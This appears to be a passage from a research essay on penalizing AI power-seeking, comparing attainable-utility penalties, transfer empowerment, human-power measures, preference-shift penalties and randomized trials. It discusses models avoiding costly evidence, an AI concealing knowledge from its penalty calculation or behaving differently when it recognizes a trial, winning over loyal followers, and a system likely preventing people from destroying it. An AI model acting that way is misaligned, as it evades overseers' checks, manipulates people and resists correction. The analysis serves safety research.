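| Conditions of inspection | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no obligations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs 60 points, no obligations | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, with a duty to fix any problem | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
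| Free, with a duty to fix any problem and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

Tafveez concludes that the models avoided evidence mainly because inspecting it lost them points or threatened the payoff from launching, rather than because they preferred ignorance. This offers little reassurance about power penalties, because a penalty that rises with knowledge also threatens the payoff. Still, two of the models always inspected evidence when doing so lost them no points, even when it could lead to cancellation. The prompt also stated openly what the models could lose by inspecting, so the test doesn't show what happens when training gradually rewards a model for failing to represent something.

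### Concealed or never learned

A system could receive a low penalty because it conceals what it knows about people's loyalties, or because it never learned about them. To conceal this knowledge, the system must represent people's loyalties, use that information to choose actions and deliberately keep it out of the penalty calculation. AI systems have hidden information from monitors in other settings, but this doesn't show that any system has done so to lower a power penalty.

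Joint training could produce an intermediate case, in which the policy learns to take sensitive requests only to officers it has won over, while the model used to calculate the penalty doesn't distinguish between officers. The system as a whole would then contain information about which officers are loyal, but no part of it would have deliberately hidden that information. Designers could look for this by checking whether the system treats loyal and neutral officers differently even though its model predicts the same behavior from both.

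If a system has never learned about loyalty, more data on how people respond to requests, or a separate objective for predicting those responses, may be enough. More data would not help if the system already knows who is loyal but leaves that knowledge out of the penalty. Adding a prediction objective doesn't show which of these problems the designer had. In Vakalis's experiment, it made the missing parameter recoverable, but the model could have learned it during the extra training.

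No published experiment appears to show that a power penalty made an agent's model of people vaguer. AUP's largest tests, which Turner describes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, could not have shown it. In the basic setup, the system explored at random for 100,000 steps, and Turner and colleagues used what it saw to train a network that compressed each view into a single number, which served as the auxiliary goal. They trained a second network over the next million steps to estimate attainable utility for this goal. They then kept that network fixed for the 3.9 million steps in which the policy learned under the penalty.

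Since the penalty could not change either network, this setup removed the incentive to make them vaguer during training. But the networks could still omit things that mattered, and the experiments did not model other agents at all. An archive of random exploration would rarely include a conversation that won someone over, so networks trained this way might never learn the effects of loyalty. Testing for the incentive would require a simulated person whose loyalty can change, a policy that learns from real rewards, and a world model trained both with and without the penalized reward.

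## Measuring the influence by other means

Most of the failures described so far occur because the penalty either relies on the system's own forecasts or counts only what the system itself could do. A designer could avoid relying on these forecasts by calculating the penalty from a separate model of people, or by running experiments on real people. Other proposals have the penalty count something else, such as how much people's actions depend on the system's, what people themselves can achieve, or how much their attitudes have changed.

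### A model of people trained only for accuracy

To stop the penalized reward from making the model vaguer, a designer can train the model separately, on prediction errors alone.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a separate model of people for systems that choose what content to show them. The model reads a record of the lists a person has seen and the items they picked, and estimates the person's current preferences, u. It then predicts which item x the person will pick from a new list s:

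P(x | s, history) = Σᵤ P(x | u, s) P(u | history)

The designer supplies P(x | u, s), the rule by which preferences lead to choices. The model learns from past records how preferences change. The researchers could then feed the model's predicted choices back into it as if they were real, to simulate how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody had deployed.

The test used simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing the users' true preferences. Each recommender's score was the sum of how much users valued its content under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The table compares the true scores with the learned model's estimates.

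| Recommender | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for engagement only | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained with a penalty on preference changes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the engagement-only one was more than twice the true score. The model was therefore least accurate about the recommender that changed people most, where a penalty is most needed. Both recommenders had trained on the learned model, so the engagement-only one might have learned to exploit the model's errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also overrated a recommender trained on the simulated users themselves (8.91 against a true score of 6.33).

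A separate model also depends on records of how people responded to earlier systems. Suppose an earlier archive system won over 5% of the officers it talked to, and the new one wins over 25%. If the officer is the only route to X, a model trained on the old records predicts that a conversation will raise the attainable utility of "X happens" by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The true gain is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, so the penalty is a fifth of what it should be. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would help a model generalize, but if a new system is more persuasive than all earlier ones, the old records contain no examples of how people respond to a system that persuasive.

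The designer can at least check some of the model's assumptions. When the researchers gave their model a wrong rule for how preferences lead to choices, it predicted choices less accurately. A designer could observe this drop in accuracy in real data without knowing anyone's preferences.

Separate training doesn't remove the developers' incentives. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that how developers train a world model, and the level of detail they choose, could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behavior.

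### How far people's actions depend on the system's

*Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's later actions. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define it as

Transfer empowerment = max over p(a) of I(Aₜ; Bₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the first agent's current action, Bₜ₊₁ is the second agent's next action, and sₜ is the current state. The formula is the same as for ordinary empowerment, except that the receiver is the second agent's behavior instead of the first agent's own sensors.

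This solves the problem of favors the system never observes, because the loyal records officer gives the system 0.53 bits of transfer empowerment whether or not the system ever learns what the officer did. Salge and Polani proposed an earlier version in 2017 that measures the effect on what the other agent *senses*. By that version, an officer who hears every request clearly and ignores them all would give the system a full bit.

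van der Heiden and colleagues used the measure as a reward. Agents that train together can come to rely on their partners behaving in a fixed way, and the reward was meant to keep them responsive. In one task, a speaker sent symbols to a listener, which had to reach a particular landmark. With three landmarks and three symbols, the reward made little difference: the listener arrived in 91% of episodes, compared with 92% for the same kind of joint training without it. A harder version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and obstacles that only the speaker could see. There the reward raised the listener's success rate from 41% to 61% and cut the share of episodes in which it hit an obstacle from 49% to 31%.

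In another task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. Transfer empowerment raised the success rate from 81% to 90%. A related measure, the information that all the agents' actions together carry about the next state, raised it to 96%. This measure also takes less computation when there are many agents, because transfer empowerment needs a separate calculation for every pair. But it doesn't show which agent influences which, and a penalty on one system's influence would need that information.

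The listener did better because it took more notice of what the speaker told it, and a penalty on transfer empowerment would discourage that. Suppose an officer asks the archive system which of two shelves a file is on, and goes to the shelf it names 99% of the time. The system's transfer empowerment is 1 − H(0.01) = 0.92 bits, much more than the 0.53 bits it gets from the loyal officer. The measure is high because the officer would also have gone to the wrong shelf if the system had named it. As van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge, the measure doesn't depend on whether the reaction is good.

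A designer could instead measure the information that passes between the two, given the state of the world. An honest system's answer depends only on where the file is, so once that is known, the answer adds no information and the score is zero. But a system that always asks a loyal officer for X also scores zero, because its requests never vary.

Delay is a problem here too, because the formula covers only the person's next action, which after a friendly conversation may just be a polite reply. To detect stored influence, the designer has to compare the person's responses to later requests with what they would have been without the conversation. One way is to vary harmless requests at random and record the answers. This needs no theory of mind, but it detects loyalty only after it has formed and only for the kinds of request the designer tries.

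Later work has not turned transfer empowerment into a penalty. In the simulations of Shah and colleagues, the calculation includes a term for how each agent's actions affect every other agent's future. They treat these terms as interference that reduces an agent's control over its own future. A measure of influence over others could start from the same terms.

### What people can still do

A designer could protect people's power instead of measuring the AI's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied a grid world containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost empowerment in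 27% to 96% of the environments.

This approach could detect an officer's loyalty to the system through its effect on third parties. Suppose the officer used to do what a visitor asked 90% of the time, but now ignores the visitor and does what the system asks. The visitor's empowerment over the archive falls from 0.53 bits to zero. This method works only if the model predicts the change in the officer's behavior, but Yang and colleagues hold the behavior of both simulated people fixed.

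Heitzig and Potham, who wrote *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment says nothing about whether people can reach their goals. Their alternative measure of a person's power is

Power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The sum covers every goal the person might have, and the system forms no beliefs about which goals they actually hold. The exponent ζ, for which the paper recommends 2, gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

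The paper combines people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power. At one setting, lowering one person's score from 1 bit to zero outweighs raising another's from 1 bit to any higher level. The system then favors actions that keep this combined power high over the long run.

To calculate C(g), the system needs a model of how each person would behave if they had each goal. The paper suggests a mixture of habit and noisy choice, in which people usually pick better options but make mistakes. Because of these mistakes, extra options can reduce a person's power, whereas ordinary empowerment would rise with every option added. If β is how consistently a person picks the best option, the ideal number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. The system also sometimes asks people to confirm an order in case they gave it by mistake.

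*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the measure with a stronger assumption. People plan as though the system will take the worst action its binding commitments allow. The purpose is to give the system a reason to make commitments, and Heitzig and Potham say the assumption is not meant to be realistic. But it means nobody in the model trusts the system further than its commitments require, and such trust is one of the main forms of stored influence.

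### Whether a loyal person would register

Whether the loyal officer counts as having lost power depends on how the model represents loyalty. Suppose the officer's own goal is equally likely to be X or Y. A neutral officer is certain to achieve whichever one they pursue, so they have 1 bit of power.

The model could represent loyalty as a habit. An officer who obeys automatically 80% of the time and otherwise pursues their own goal does as asked 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. If the system asks for X and Y equally often, the officer achieves whichever goal they have with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Their power falls to log₂(2 × 0.36) = −0.47 bits, so the measure shows a large loss.

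The model could instead represent loyalty as a new goal, so that the officer now wants what the system wants. An officer who pursued X would still be certain to achieve it, as would one who pursued Y, so the officer's power is still 1 bit. The system could convert every officer in the archive to its goal without reducing this measure.

The calculation might also miss the harm to other people. When the paper calculates one person's chances, it averages everyone else's behavior over all the goals those people might have. A visitor who needs X therefore has a 50% chance of getting it from the officer both before and after the conversion, because the calculation doesn't use the officer's actual goal.

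The paper suggests a compromise in which the system learns what people want and gives more weight to those goals. This would detect the conversion, but might count it as a gain in the officer's power. Suppose the officer can attain X for certain and Y half the time. With equal weights, the average of C(g)² is 0.625. If the conversation raises X's weight to 90%, the average rises to 0.925, and the officer seems to have gained 0.57 bits of power.

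Protecting people's power doesn't necessarily limit the AI's power. According to the paper, its system would probably let people pause it in most cases but usually prevent them from destroying it, since they would lose its help for good. The system might also gain more power for itself than for the people it helps, or mislead people about each other's behavior if that helped them cooperate. One proposed remedy for over-dependence is to make the system plan as though it might break down at any time. Someone who can attain eight goals with its help but only two without it would then not count as having the full 3 bits of power.

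### A chain of bounds

The different measures of human power are related. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that, over a fixed period,

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

Here G is the goal a person pursues, ξ is the course of events that follows, and A is the person's actions. I(G; ξ) is how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching events. I(A → ξ) is how much information the person's actual actions carry into events. B is a minimum calculated from the person's power in Heitzig and Potham's sense. If people usually attain what they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result, so I(G; ξ) must be substantial. With two equally likely goals, each attained 90% of the time, B is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits.

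The bounds don't work in reverse, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give them control of a board with seven switches unrelated to their goals, which provides 9 bits of empowerment but no way to attain any goal. If the robot instead lets them reach every goal, their empowerment is only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximized human empowerment would choose the board.

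In the other example, a person uses an interface to pursue one of two goals. It delivers the right result 90% of the time and otherwise fails, so events reveal 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires it to deliver the opposite result and the person keeps using it as before, events still reveal 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the rewiring can work out what the person wanted. But the person never gets it, so B falls from 0.53 to zero.

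The measures also disagree in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. In only 58% of the environments, the situation with the most empowerment also revealed the most about the person's goal.

They also derived a minimum for I(G; ξ) that a designer could estimate from records of a deployed system:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

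where p is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q is the average share of all the candidate goals that events happen to satisfy. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and one goal satisfied on average, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. The designer has to know which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the figure for monitoring and not for training, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

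The chain relies on a model of how people would pursue goals they may not hold, so, as the paper acknowledges, its results apply to real people only as far as that model is accurate. Even an accurate model would not reveal the officer's conversion, because someone who adopts the system's goals and then attains them 90% of the time has the same p as before. If the system persuaded people to want things that are easier to get, p would rise. The formula's assumption that every goal is equally likely would no longer hold, but neither p nor q would show this. To detect the change, the designer would have to track which goals people choose. For example, if officers who once wanted X and Y equally often now want X 90% of the time, the entropy of their goals has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

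### Penalizing changes of mind

The recommender study penalized such changes directly. Carroll and colleagues chose two "safe" ways for preferences to develop: staying as they were, or changing as they would under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They then measured how far people's preferences had moved from a safe course by

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

xₜ is a list of numbers describing the features of the item a person picks at step t, and uₜ is a matching list showing how much they care about each feature. Multiplying the two lists gives the item's value to that person, and D compares that value with the item's value under the safe preferences.

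The engagement-only recommender drove the simulated users' preferences towards one spot, where their choices were easier to predict. Its content was worth 7.49 to them under their new preferences but −0.08 under their original ones. The penalty lowered the value under their new preferences to 5.28 and raised the value under their original ones to 6.21. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulating users, which some real services may not do.

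For stored influence, D has a weakness that resembles the planning-horizon problem. Loyalty might change only how much the officer values helping the system. The old and new preferences would then give the same value to choices that have nothing to do with the system, so D would stay at zero until the officer began doing favors for it. A designer could compare the two sets of preferences directly, but would then also penalize changes that never affect what the officer does.

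False alarms are the harder problem, because people change their minds for good reasons and no list of safe changes can cover every case. For example, an officer who learns from the system that a filing rule is out of date and stops following it would look much like one who has fallen under the system's influence.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe a person by a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how the person judges what the system does. Their definition of influence applies an inaction baseline to minds, since a system influences someone if this state develops differently from how it would if the system did nothing.

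In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates being converted at −100, but once converted he rates each further dose of the same influence at +100. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that used only his original ratings would not convert him, but if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one.

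The paper compares eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The strictest forbids any influence, which leaves doing nothing as the only option in most of the examples. In the archive, it would rule out any routine conversation with a 1% chance of making an officer loyal. Another objective allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after, considers the result at least as good as inaction. This would protect Bob, since his original self objects. But an officer who doesn't care whether X or Y happens has no reason to object to becoming loyal, so this rule might not prevent the system from gaining a follower.

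Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence. With a different story about Bob and the same numbers, the influence can seem desirable. Teaching and therapy are supposed to change people. A penalty on changes of mind therefore requires a judgment about which changes are legitimate, as well as an accurate model of the person.

### Experiments on people

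Researchers can measure the influence directly instead of modeling people. Gausen describes five ways the UK's AI Security Institute and others do this. The simplest is to test whether a system refuses requests to manipulate someone. Evaluators can also run the system against simulated users, have experts try to make it misbehave, or monitor records of real use. The most expensive is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to talk to different versions of a system.

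Gausen's team considers trials with human participants the gold standard. Automated tests can detect a persuasive argument, but its effect depends on who reads it, what they already believed, how long they have been talking to the system, and where. The team's trials have involved nearly 100,000 people, 77,000 of them in a single study of persuasion.

The month-long trial of AI companionship shows how precise such an experiment can be. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. (Gausen's figure of 3,500 may include related experiments.) The researchers adjusted the model's activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking, after checking with another 297 people that the adjustment worked in even steps and didn't damage the model's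 other abilities. According to Gausen, people became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions. A penalty that assumed attachment always rises with relationship-seeking would wrongly be highest for the most relationship-seeking version.

In the archive, a trial would randomly assign officers to the system's usual conversation or to an unrelated one. Months later, the system would ask each officer for X or Y, also chosen at random, and the researchers would compare how often the two groups complied. This measures favors rather than opinions, and it requires neither a theory of mind nor the system's own forecasts.

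However, a trial can easily miss rare loyalty. If the conversation wins over a quarter of the officers, average compliance rises from 50% to 60%, and a trial with nearly 400 officers per group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it wins over one officer in forty, compliance rises by only one percentage point, and the trial needs about 39,000 officers per group for the same chance of detecting it. A system with a million users would gain 25,000 followers at that rate.

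Researchers also can't ask trial participants for the dangerous favors that matter most, so they have to use harmless substitutes. An AI system might behave differently if it recognized that it was in a trial. Measuring the effects takes months of follow-up, and developers may have replaced the model by then.

A trial result is an average over many people, so a system can't use it alone to decide how much to penalize its next remark to one officer. The result may be most useful for correcting a model that predicts individual effects. In the earlier example, the separately trained model predicted a gain of 0.02 from each conversation. A trial would have found a gain of 0.10, and the designer could have made the penalty five times as large until there was better data for retraining the model.

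| Method | Need for theory of mind | Dependence on the system's own estimates | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a separately trained model | Moderate: the model must predict how persuasion changes behavior, though it can learn this from past records | Low, if only prediction errors train the model | Moderate: as with AUP, honestly earned cooperation also counts |
| Transfer empowerment | None if the designer varies requests and records the answers | None if measured that way, high if the system forecasts the answers | Very common: good advice can score higher than obedience |
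| Measures of human power | High: most need a model of how people would pursue goals they may not have | High, if they use the system's own world model | Few from loyalty, since they can miss a change of goals altogether |
| Penalties on changes of mind | Highest: they need people's actual attitudes and how these would have developed without the system | Low with a separate model of people, otherwise high | Common: learning and ordinary changes of mind also count |
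| Randomized trials | None | None | Few, but harmless influence needs separate judgment |
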